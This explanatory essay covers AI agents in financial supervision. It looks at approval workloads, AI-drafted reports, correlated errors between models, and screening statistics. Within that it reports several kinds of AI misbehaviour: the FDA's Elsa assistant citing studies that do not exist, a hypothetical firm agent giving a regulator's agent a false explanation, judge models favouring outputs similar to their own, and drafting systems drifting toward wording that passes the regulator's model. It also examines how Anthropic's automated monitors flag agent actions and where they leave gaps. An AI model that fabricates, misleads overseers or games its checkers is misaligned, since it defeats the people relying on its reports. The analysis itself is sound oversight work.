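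He acknowledges that the details aren't ready. The FCA would need protocols for identifying agents, limiting their permissions, auditing them and escalating problems to people. He leaves open whether the whole system needs machine-readable data or the FCA should allow such exchanges case by case. Large firms could probably join sooner than small ones.

Mills's limit on autonomy comes with a short but important exception. Human supervisors stay responsible for engagement with firms "(outside agent-to-agent communication)".

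Consider a small broker whose trade reports start arriving two days late. The FCA's agent asks the broker's agent for the reason. The broker's agent blames a software upgrade and attaches a log, and the FCA's agent marks the issue as explained. Nobody has proposed a supervisory action, so there is nothing for a supervisor to approve and she may never see the exchange. If the explanation is true, this is an excellent result, because everyone has avoided a pointless letter. If the broker was hiding manipulative trades, the regulator has a missed case at a step where its approver had no part. (If both agents run on similar models, they may also find the same bad explanation convincing.)

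The example is invented, and the FCA could prevent the problem it describes by sending supervisors a sample of the issues that agents close. But an approval rule that applies only to actions won't catch it.

### The inventory filled in

The table below applies the five questions to the sixth recommendation. "Inferred" marks an answer that follows from Mills's description but isn't stated in it, and "open" marks a question the recommendation doesn't answer.

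| Step | Who chooses the cases | Who reads the source material | Who decides | If nobody acts | Who can reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching markets for outliers | Agent | Agent | Agent, on what to escalate (inferred) | Firms it doesn't escalate get no attention (inferred) | Supervisor, if she looks (inferred) |
| Sorting and testing firms' submissions | Agent | Agent | Supervisor, at "judgement points" | Open | Open |
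| Questioning a firm's agent | Agent | Agents on both sides | Agent, within its permissions (inferred) | Open | Open |
| Issuing information requests and findings | Agent proposes | Agent; supervisor sees at least the draft | Supervisor | Open | Open |
| Routine, lower-risk processes | Software (inferred) | Software (inferred) | Software (inferred) | The result takes effect (inferred) | Open |
| Intervention and enforcement | AI identifies, supervisor selects (inferred) | Open | Supervisor | No action (inferred) | Firm, through existing appeals (inferred) |

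People appear mostly in the "who decides" column. Mills says several times that judgement stays with human supervisors. But agents do most of the choosing and reading, which determines what the supervisors get to judge.

For market data, that is hardly a loss. A person reading one row a second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to get through a single day's billion rows, so the FCA needs some kind of software to pick out the suspicious ones. The agent should be compared with a simpler alert system, and it could easily be better. But supervisors do read firms' written submissions today, so there the agents would be replacing a human reader.

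The row for routine processes seems hard to reconcile with the limit. Mills wants AI to "automate routine, lower-risk processes", and a process that runs without anyone's approval looks like the Observer level. Automating these processes may be sensible, since acknowledging a form or chasing a late fee doesn't need an examiner's judgement and mistakes are easy to correct. But the category could grow, because a busy office has an incentive to describe more of its processes as routine.

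For the most important steps, the table has the least information about what happens if nobody acts. This gap is understandable, because the document is a strategic review that proposes a phased approach, and project teams tend to settle such defaults later. But if nobody chooses them deliberately, the software's designer will set them while building the approval screen.

### When approval is a judgement and when it is a signature

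The Approver level can describe either a supervisor who studies each proposed action and rejects many of them or one who clicks "approve" all day. The level doesn't specify how many cases each supervisor gets or what happens to the ones she doesn't reach, though these account for much of the difference.

The first responder is to supervise 9,000 firms. Suppose six people approve its proposals, and in a quiet period it proposes an action against 1% of the firms each week. (The six people and the rates used here are made up, since the FCA hasn't announced any.) Each supervisor then receives 15 of the 90 weekly proposals and, in a 37.5-hour week, has two and a half hours for each one. In that time she can open the transactions, look at the firm's history, ring the firm and disagree with the agent.

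Then someone makes the agent more sensitive, and it proposes action against 10% of firms a week. Each supervisor now has 150 proposals and 15 minutes for each if she does nothing else. If meetings and other duties take half her week, she has seven and a half minutes for each, enough to read the agent's summary and check that the letter has the right name on it. Her job title, her screen and the agent's autonomy level have not changed.

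The FCA's workload will grow. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* puts the number of firms whose conduct it already regulates at roughly 35,500, so another 60,000 would bring the total to 2.7 times that number. The work will grow by less than that, because the FCA will supervise the new firms only for money laundering, and it may also hire more people. Still, a regulator that buys AI to handle more firms with the same staff is planning for each person to handle more cases.

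The default settles what happens to the overflow. Suppose that a proper check takes an hour. Our supervisor can then check about 38 of her 150 proposals, which leaves 112 a week. The designer has three choices for them:

- Hold. The proposals wait until she gets to them. After four weeks there are about 450 in the queue, and her manager can see that something is wrong.
- Send. The proposals take effect after a set time. Firms receive 112 requests a week that no person has checked, and there is no backlog to alert anyone. This is delegation.
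- Drop. The proposals lapse after a set time. No firm suffers an unjustified request, but every real problem among the 112 becomes a missed case.

Holding is the safest of the three for anything serious because it makes overload visible, but it isn't sufficient by itself. A manager who sees 450 items in a queue may ask for more staff, or may ask why the supervisor is so slow, and the supervisor can empty the queue in an afternoon by no longer reading the items. Sending may be better for a minor request that a firm can answer in five minutes, because an unnecessary question does little harm and a long delay could let a real problem get worse. Dropping suits very little in supervision, except perhaps alerts that lose their value within hours, and even then the regulator should count how many lapse.

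Mills warns that human oversight of AI at firms is "not a simple safeguard" and can weaken when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. He wants firms to decide where they need human approval, what the reviewer should see and how to record a challenge. He also says the FCA's own use of AI should meet the standards it expects of firms.

According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA now tells firms that human involvement is an important protection, but that they shouldn't rely too heavily on a person to step in and prevent bad outcomes. If people repeatedly have to intervene, the firm should consider changing the system or how it uses it. A bank questioned by the FCA about a faulty lending agent could not simply reply that a member of staff approves every decision, and the FCA should not give that answer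 about its own systems either.

For any row where the entry under "who decides" is a human approver, the inventory also needs the number of cases per person per week, the time a proper check takes, and the number of proposals that people changed or rejected last month. A supervisor who rejects nothing may be inattentive or may have an excellent agent, and finding out which requires a test with known faults. The workload figures are less ambiguous, since an approver who has 150 cases a week, each needing an hour to check, is not checking most of them properly.

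## Reports written by AI and read by AI

Most oversight starts with a firm's report on itself. Every quarter or year, someone at the firm gathers the figures, explains why they changed and sends the regulator a signed document. AI is changing this in two ways. A language model can draft the report from the firm's records, or a data feed can replace the report by sending the records themselves to the regulator daily or more often.

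Regulators are preparing to read with AI too. The FCA announced in 2026 that it plans to use generative AI to review documents from firms and speed up its decisions, according to the National Law Review. It is less clear how many firms use AI to draft what they send. Finastra, which sells software to banks, surveyed more than 1,500 senior executives at large financial firms. Computer Weekly reports in *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* that 71% were running or piloting AI for "data analysis and reporting". That category would include a sales report for the board, so the figure doesn't measure how many regulatory returns AI writes.

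### What a feed gains and what it leaves out

Suppose complaints about a lender double in February. If the lender reports once a year, the regulator may not find out until the following January, and the lender will have had eleven months to prepare an explanation. A daily feed would show the rise almost at once, and the lender couldn't round the figure down or leave it out. If every lender sends the same fields, the regulator can also check whether complaints rose everywhere or only at this one.

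AI can help a small firm with no compliance department cheaply produce a clear report that links every figure to the record behind it. Such a report could easily be more honest than one written by an officer who has spent two weeks looking for wording that flatters the firm.

But a feed contains only the fields that somebody thought of in advance. If the lender's customers start using AI agents to complain, the feed will show a jump in complaints. A person who handles them might add that a third are duplicates, and that counting complaints no longer measures dissatisfaction very well. If the feed has no field for that remark, the regulator won't see it. This is a serious loss for experimentalist oversight, which depends on regulators learning when a measure has stopped working.

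An AI-drafted report has room for the remark, but there may be nobody to make it. Authors find out what they don't understand by writing, as Northgate's manager did with the claim form, and defending the report tests them again. When a supervisor rings to ask why refusals rose in March, the author may explain, admit that she doesn't know or become defensive, and the supervisor learns something from each response. Supervisors could also tell from a confused report that the firm itself was confused. If the firm's AI system writes the report and answers the questions, the supervisor may get a fluent explanation of something that nobody at the firm understands. Mills's plan for supervisory agents to question firms' agents could make this routine.

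The firm could have somebody read the draft carefully enough to defend it, but finding the time is difficult. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company that develops the Claude models. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They turned to what the researchers call "meta-work", building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring the results.

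Output also rose, including the number of contracts processed, so the company did benefit. But this is an extreme case, and the research covered Anthropic's use of its own product. An ordinary bank's compliance office is unlikely to look like this yet. If it did, its staff might find it much easier to defend their monitoring tools than to defend the report.

### How much firms let agents do

The best recent evidence on British firms is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, about two firms, had given any agent broad autonomy.

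Most of the AI agents make recommendations and leave a person to decide and act, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Firms are comfortable using agents for internal productivity, coding and messages to customers. Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

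This is reassuring about trading but much less so about reporting. An agent that drafts a regulatory return for a manager to send is the kind of decision support firms already accept, and it would count as low autonomy even if the manager sent every draft without reading it. The firms also supplied the answers themselves, and the Legal 500 article warns that these describe the participants rather than the whole sector.

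Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that surveyed firms consider highly material, and 81% of firms rely on contracts and the suppliers' assurances. Only 24% say they understand the suppliers' systems in depth, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays one from the *Financial Times*. A manager who vouches for a report from such a system may be repeating the supplier's assurances.

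The market for the underlying models is also concentrated. Lewis Silkin notes that the three largest providers of access to models account for 54% of the relationships firms reported. If a regulator uses a popular model to read firms' returns, models from the same company will probably have written some of them.

### A report on AI that AI scored

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed report on AI's role in which AI did the scoring. No regulator had requested it, but one that wanted to know how much control people retain over a firm's work might well ask for something similar.

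Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The R&D Automation Index measures the first of these.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI argued that forecasters rely too much on things that are easy to measure and should track the automation of research more directly. The scale, which differs from Mills's five autonomy levels, measures how automated a task is. Raj describes the relevant levels in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI is not involved. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of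 a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging* that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models then rated the work. They put 26% of it at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

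Anthropic disclosed that its models did the scoring. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Few firms volunteer this much, but readers still can't tell from the disclosure how large the error might be.

The index could be too high or too low. Suppose a researcher works out a plan with a colleague over lunch, then types one line asking Claude to carry it out. The written record shows a general instruction followed by a lot of work by Claude, so a rater might put the task at level 4 even though people did the important thinking. The rating would be too low if Claude chose the direction and a researcher wrote up the result as her own.

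The records aren't independent of AI either. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents taking part in the company's Slack chats, so one AI system may have written part of the evidence that another rated. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate August's work than February's, the change of rater could explain some of the rise.

Anthropic's figures on oversight raise a similar problem. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious.

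BusinessToday reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. The weekly total must therefore be between 50 and 100 million, of which people see about one in every one to two million. No company could read them all, and it is sensible to start with the most alarming cases. But those 50 cases can't show how often the monitors wrongly pass a transcript as harmless. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of the transcripts they passed.

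Anthropic's figure for computing power is more reliable, because the company can measure how long its chips run. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research. But someone still has to decide what counts as safety work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls the figure conservative, because the company counted as capability work anything that helped safety and capability equally.

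### What an outside check would need

A serious check of the 26% figure would start with the full list of tasks and the weight given to each, because a checker who sees only the rated tasks can't tell which ones were left out. The checker would then draw a random sample of tasks and get the original records for them. People who hadn't seen the model's ratings would rate the sampled tasks on Epoch's scale and interview the researchers who had worked on them. The checker would also need the instructions given to the rating model, and would rerun February's tasks with August's rater to see whether the figure still rose between the two months. The checker would also need permission to publish the result if it differed from 26%.

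If the tasks count equally, a sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share at level 4 to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 26% from 15%, but not from 23%. At an hour a task, the sample would take one person about eleven weeks, which a company running 30,000 agents could afford.

Outsiders have already done part of this kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence that the public couldn't see. METR had far more access than outsiders usually have, but it still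 relied on Anthropic to answer its questions.

Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the public's evidence on this subject is for now "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

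Some of the evidence can be gathered without an AI rater. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that include capital's share of research spending, roughly the part spent on things like computers rather than people. An accountant can work that out from invoices and payroll. The measure is crude because the share also rises when chips get more expensive. But if Claude's share of the work grew from almost nothing to a quarter while spending patterns stayed the same, someone should ask why.

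### Two readers with the same blind spots

The cheapest check on an AI-written or AI-scored report is to have a second model read it. This helps less if the second model misses the same faults as the first. Two systems have correlated errors when they make errors on the same cases more often than would happen by chance.

Suppose that two checks each miss a share p of the faulty reports. The share that both miss is:

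p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is what chance alone would produce. The second adds the overlap, where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks always miss the same reports.

If two checks each miss 10% of faulty reports, one check alone lets through 10 of every 100. Adding the second reduces this to 1 if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.6, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 of every 100. The regulator then still misses 64% of the faulty reports it would have missed with one check.

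By the same arithmetic, a mediocre reader can be a better second check than an excellent one. A person who misses 30% of faults, but whose errors are independent of the first model's, would let through only 3 of the 100. Even someone who missed 60% would let through 6, slightly fewer than the second model. Real people's errors won't be fully independent, since some faults are hard for everyone and a person who has read the model's summary may repeat its mistakes. Still, a human reader's lower accuracy is not a good enough reason to drop them.

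Nobody has published a value of ρ that a regulator could simply adopt for AI systems reading regulatory reports. But researchers have shown that language models make surprisingly similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The data covered 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, random picks would have matched a third of the time, and the models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, random picks would have matched 12.7% of the time, and the models matched 42.3% of the time.

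The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. It can't be used for ρ in the formula, because ρ measures how often the models fail on the same case.

Using another supplier helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for other characteristics, two models from the same company matched more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. These differences are small compared with how often models from different companies match. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

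A related problem appears when one model marks another's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave 39 models 8,707 questions, each in multiple-choice and free-text versions. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

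Their measure of similarity, CAPA, allows for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

"Chance agreement" is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike.

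All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is expected, because a capable judge tends to resemble other capable models, which deserve good marks. But the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

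This preference for similar output can arise from shared errors alone, because a judge that has a fact wrong will accept the same mistake from another model. Kim and colleagues also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, since a judge with the wrong answer marks the right one as an error. A regulator's model might therefore mark down the one firm whose report contains correct information that the model lacks.

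If reports score better when the model that drafts them resembles the one that reads them, firms have a reason to draft with the regulator's model. Nobody would have to plan this. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could gradually come to manipulate prices by reacting to one another. Drafting systems that firms adjust after each response from the regulator could similarly settle on whatever wording the regulator accepts, though this is a guess.

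Both studies rely mainly on exam questions, which are quite different from a bank's annual return, and on models from before mid-2025. Goel and colleagues say that they established a correlation, not a cause. Among the 130 models they compared, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Today's stronger models could therefore make even more similar mistakes than the ones tested, but that is an extrapolation. A regulator should measure ρ for its own pair of systems by running both on reports whose faults it already knows. If each system misses the faults in 10 of 100 reports, and 4 of those reports are the same for both, ρ is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33. An estimate from so few misses is rough, so several hundred reports would be better.

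Errors can also coincide for reasons unrelated to the models. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium is a British forum where firms and financial authorities discuss AI. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* record members' view in February 2026 that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce correlated failures "even where the underlying AI models differ". This was a discussion rather than a study, but AI models that read the same report all depend on it. If the report leaves out several hundred disputes, every model that reads only the report will miss them.

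### Four remedies, tried on one report

A regulator can get a second view from four main sources: a different model, the firm's original records, direct accounts from staff and affected people, and an attestation, which is a signed statement by a named person that the report is true.

A hypothetical lender uses AI to refuse loans. Its AI-drafted report claims that loan officers reviewed 4,800 refusals and changed 288, or 5%. The report has four faults. The percentage is wrong, since 288 out of 4,800 is 6%. Half the "reviews" lasted less than ten seconds, because the software counts opening a file as a review. Branch managers have told officers, but never in writing, to leave refusals alone at the end of the month. The online form also discourages some people from applying, so they never appear as refusals.

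| Fault | Different model | Original records | Named person's attestation | Accounts from staff and affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong percentage | Finds it | Find it | Probably finds it | Unlikely to find it |
| Ten-second reviews | Misses it | Find it in the time logs | Finds it if she checks the logs | Probably find it, from officers |
| Spoken instruction | Misses it | Miss it | May find it, if she asks around before signing | Find it, if officers feel safe |
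| Discouraged applicants | Misses it | Find it only if the form saves abandoned applications | Unlikely to find it | May find it, if applicants realise what happened |

The different model does poorly here because three of the four faults lie outside the text. It is still worth using because it costs almost nothing and catches slips a tired person would miss. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of models against cases with known answers, which is a better way to choose the second model than going by its supplier.

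To check a report against original records, the regulator has to draw a random sample itself. If 3% of the records have a fault, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. A data feed helps because the regulator already holds some of the records and the firm can't tidy them first. But the lender's AI may have written the case notes, and the regulator would then be checking one AI-written account against another. Time stamps, payments and recorded calls are less likely to share the report's errors.

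An attestation adds no information by itself, but it gives someone with something to lose a reason to ask questions before signing. The FCA already expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500. But a manager who signs a 200-page report can't have checked all of it, and if an outside supplier built the system, she may not be able to. It is more useful for her to attest that she read 40 specific files, disagreed with the system on three and can explain why. A supervisor can then call her without warning and ask about one of the files. The supervisor should accept "I don't know, I'll find out" as an answer, because otherwise managers will have the AI prepare better answers for them.

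Of the four remedies, only accounts from staff and applicants don't pass through the firm's systems or its management. They are also the least representative. Angry people write more often than contented ones, officers may fear for their jobs, and an applicant can't complain about an AI decision if she thinks a person made it. The Competition and Markets Authority now tells businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with AI where this could affect their decisions, which helps a little. The regulator can also contact some officers and applicants at random, so that it hears from more than the people who volunteer. It should have a person read some of the replies in full, because if the usual model summarises them all, the regulator will again miss what that model overlooks.

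The last two columns of the table matter most to a regulator that wants to know whether people still have a say, and any extra time is probably best spent first on staff accounts. Twenty half-hour conversations with loan officers would take ten hours and might well uncover both the ten-second reviews and the spoken instruction, which no model could find in the report.

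## Sorting and summarising incoming reports

Supervisors must choose from thousands of reports which ones to check against a firm's records or follow up by phone. Software increasingly makes this selection, and it also writes the summary that the supervisor reads first.

Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, a stocktake for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, describes one tool that does both jobs. Every year, outside auditors write long reports on whether payment firms comply with the rules, in formats that range from scanned pages to slides. The authority's tool handles them in this order:

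1. Software extracts the text, including any text inside images and tables.
2. A language model summarises the text by topic.
3. The model grades how well the firm complies with the rules.
4. A dashboard displays the results for all the firms.
5. Supervisors use the dashboard to choose which firms to examine and which may deserve enforcement.

People become involved at the fifth step, although somebody also had to choose the topics and define the grades beforehand. An error at any earlier step can keep them from noticing a firm. For instance, if the software can't read a scanned table, the model may grade the report as if the table didn't exist. A sensible design would leave the grade blank and send the unreadable file to a person. If the model grades its own summary instead of the full text, a passage missing from the summary can't affect the grade.

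Some scoring systems rank reports instead of applying a fixed threshold. Examiners work down the list until they run out of time, so the effective threshold depends on staffing. If two examiners are ill for a month, reports that somebody would have read the month before go unread.

### What supervisors use, and what worries them

Prenio surveyed 42 financial authorities between January and March 2025. Of these, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, including 12 that were already using it. Those 12 mostly used it to draft and edit inspection reports, or to summarise and translate news and filings, often with public products such as ChatGPT. Tools for checking a document against the rules were mostly still experimental or in development.

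Respondents most often named finding information faster as a benefit. Their main difficulties in fitting the tools into supervisory work were staff acceptance and inaccurate output. Some authorities nevertheless expected AI to give them more accurate information, which surprised Prenio. He suggests that authorities worry less about errors when staff can treat the tool as an optional reference. Only one authority had a generative tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

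*Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, a World Bank report by Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues (2025), surveyed 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, 17 of them in Africa. Many used off-the-shelf tools to draft and summarise. None of the African authorities yet used AI for core tasks such as inspections or spotting anomalies. A few authorities elsewhere had gone further, and one had a tool that searches a bank's loans for losses the bank hasn't properly recognised. The authorities worried about data breaches, dependence on a few global suppliers and staff relying on AI instead of their own judgement. Several insisted that supervisors should keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them.

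Like Mills's limit on autonomy, this rule covers only the cases that reach a supervisor.

### How many problems a good screen misses

The regulator in the earlier example has 10,000 reports, 100 of which conceal a serious problem. Its screening system might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the problem reports, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it correctly leaves alone 95% of the sound ones. These rates would be good for a task like this.

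| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The system flags 90 of the 100 problem reports (90%) and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones (5%). Examiners therefore receive 585 flagged reports, and about one in six or seven has a real problem.

An examiner now reads 6.5 reports for each problem she finds, compared with 100 when she read at random. At two reports a day, reading all the flagged reports would take 293 working days, so one full-time examiner with some help from another could finish them in a year.

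The ten missed cases are among the 9,415 unflagged reports, about one in every 940. Examiners can't work out how many cases were missed from the flagged reports alone. They know that 90 of the 585 flagged reports were bad, but those 90 could be 90% of all the bad reports, if ten were missed, or only half, if another 90 were missed.

They could check some unflagged reports at random. Suppose they read 500:

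- Each missed case has a 500 in 9,415 chance of being in the sample, or 5.3%.
- It therefore has a 94.7% chance of staying out.
- The chance that all ten stay out is 0.947 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 58%.
- That leaves a 42% chance of finding even one.

In general, for a sample of n reports from N that contain m missed cases:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

To be 95% sure of finding at least one missed case, the examiners must keep the chance of finding none to 5%. If there are ten missed cases, each must have a 74.1% chance of staying out of the sample, since 0.741 to the tenth power is 0.05. The sample must therefore contain 25.9% of the unflagged reports, or about 2,440. Reading that many would take five and a half of the regulator's six examiners all year. Adding the 585 flagged reports brings the total to 3,025, but the six examiners can read only 2,640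 a year.

If the examiners find no problems in a sample of 500 from the unflagged pile, the regulator can say with reasonable confidence only that the system missed fewer than about 55 cases, not that it missed none. If the pile held 55 problems, a sample of 500 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. With 55 missed cases, the system's sensitivity would be 90 out of 145, or 62%.

The examiners could also pool their samples from several years. If the system and the reports stay much the same, five annual samples of 500 have a better than 90% chance of including at least one missed case. If the supplier updated the system in the third year, that estimate would no longer hold, because the earlier samples would come from the old version.

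### A case in six days

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), provides a recent example of a fast alert. The journalists Chakraborty and Bhatia describe dozens of analysts using AI tools to search trading data for anomalies and to match promotional posts on social media with trades in the same shares. In August 2026, SEBI acted against a unit of the bank JPMorgan six days after the regulator's surveillance systems flagged suspicious trading.

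The trading took place in a closing auction that India had introduced ten days earlier. Traders submit orders for about ten minutes while the exchange publishes the prices those orders imply. The exchange then sets one closing price for each share. On 13 August, the closing value of the Sensex share index determined the payout on that week's index options, so some traders could profit by moving the index.

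In Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Ex-Parte Interim Order in the matter of manipulative trades during CAS* (2026), SEBI says that the implied value of the index jumped by 362 points in two seconds. It says that Copthall Mauritius Investment, a JPMorgan unit, placed 99.9% of the limit buy orders by value in those two seconds, at prices close to the highest allowed. SEBI also alleges that a Mumbai broker pushed the index down with sell orders, 99% of which the broker cancelled.

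SEBI issued the order before hearing from either firm, and its findings are provisional. Chakraborty and Bhatia report that SEBI has since lifted the trading ban, after impounding the alleged gains, and is still investigating. The Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan unit plans to seek clarification on SEBI's market manipulation order* reports that Copthall was likely to ask for clarification and did not then expect to appeal.

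Six days is very quick. In SEBI's earlier case against the trading firm Jane Street, which denies manipulation, the order came a year after the July 2024 request for an examination (*Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group*). But that case covered trading across many expiry days, while the August case covered ten minutes. The new auction also helped, since SEBI designed it partly to make manipulation easier to see.

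How much AI contributed to the case is therefore uncertain. Chakraborty and Bhatia, citing unnamed sources, report that an AI alert was only one of the factors behind it. A much simpler alarm could probably have caught a 362-point jump caused by one buyer. SEBI requires officials to review its AI systems' output, which protects firms from bad alerts, but one success can't show how much manipulation triggers no alert.

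### A test on solved cases

South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) has tested its tools more openly. It polices crypto trading with two systems. ORBIT watches the market for possible cases, and VISTA analyses suspects' trades once an investigation has opened, according to Asia Today's *AI로 수상한 거래 적발… 금감원, 가상자산 불공정거래 단속 고도화*.

Investigators used to search a suspect's trades by hand for periods of manipulation. VISTA now divides the suspect's trading history into intervals, some only seconds long, and checks every one for abnormal trading. In the FSS's tests on completed investigations, the algorithm found every interval the investigators had found, plus some they would have struggled to detect, as 김 reports in *가상자산 시세조종 AI로 잡아낸다…초 단위 분석 알고리즘 개발*.

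A second algorithm looks for accounts that work together. It compresses hundreds of facts about each account's trading into three to five variables and groups accounts that behave alike. Any group that contains a known suspect becomes a suspected ring. TokenPost's *Seoul's Market Watchdog Turns to AI to Catch Crypto Manipulators* (2026) reports that the FSS tested the algorithm on three real cases. It found all the known suspect accounts in each case and flagged further accounts in two of them. The FSS acknowledged that the algorithm still has trouble classifying small groups.

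Completed cases are a reasonable first test, because a tool that failed on them would be useless. But they can't show whether the tool would catch manipulation that investigators missed. If a market had 100 manipulations and investigators caught 70, a tool that found the same 70 would score 100% on the completed cases but miss 30% of the manipulation. The tool and the investigators may well overlook the same things (another case of correlated errors), especially if its designers use past cases to decide what it should look for. TokenPost reports that the FSS planned to design ORBIT this way, using patterns from earlier enforcement.

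The extra accounts the tool flagged could belong to accomplices whom the investigators overlooked, or to innocent people who happen to trade similarly. The FSS would have to investigate them to find out.

Three cases is also a very small sample. A tool that finds every known account in only 37% of cases would still succeed in all three about one time in twenty. By the same standard, a perfect record over 40 cases would rule out a success rate much below 93%. South Korea may not have many more cases than that to test on, since 한 (2026), in *가상자산 이용자 보호법 시행 2년···당국, 제도·감시 강화 속도낸다*, counts just over 40 investigations in the first two years of the country's crypto law.

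The search for new cases seems to be producing results. According to TokenPost, the FSS opened no investigations on its own initiative in 2024, seven in 2025 and six in the first four months of 2026. The 2024 figure is a poor baseline because the law only took effect that July.

In August 2026 the FSS gave AI a larger role in choosing cases. The Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Coin Trading, No More* describes a system that uses market data, complaints, whistleblower reports and press coverage to select abnormal transactions for closer analysis. The earlier tests don't cover this task, because VISTA's algorithms start from a suspect. The new system has to find suspects among ordinary traders, which makes false alarms and missed cases much more likely.

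The FSS expects its grouping algorithm to improve as cases accumulate. It probably will, for the kinds of ring that investigators already catch. A manipulation that nobody notices never becomes a case, so the algorithm can't learn from it. Random checks would help too, because any missed manipulation they uncover could go into the next round of development.

### Invented studies at the Food and Drug Administration

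Summaries bring a different kind of error, hallucination, which means presenting invented material as fact. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may go on sale, launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Elsa can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). Later that month, officials told a conference that they had taken critical steps to keep it from hallucinating, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate* (2025).

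In July, CNN published accounts from six current and former FDA officials. Three employees said that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist or had misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one source said. Another, quoted by Futurism, complained that the extra vigilance Elsa required wasted time.

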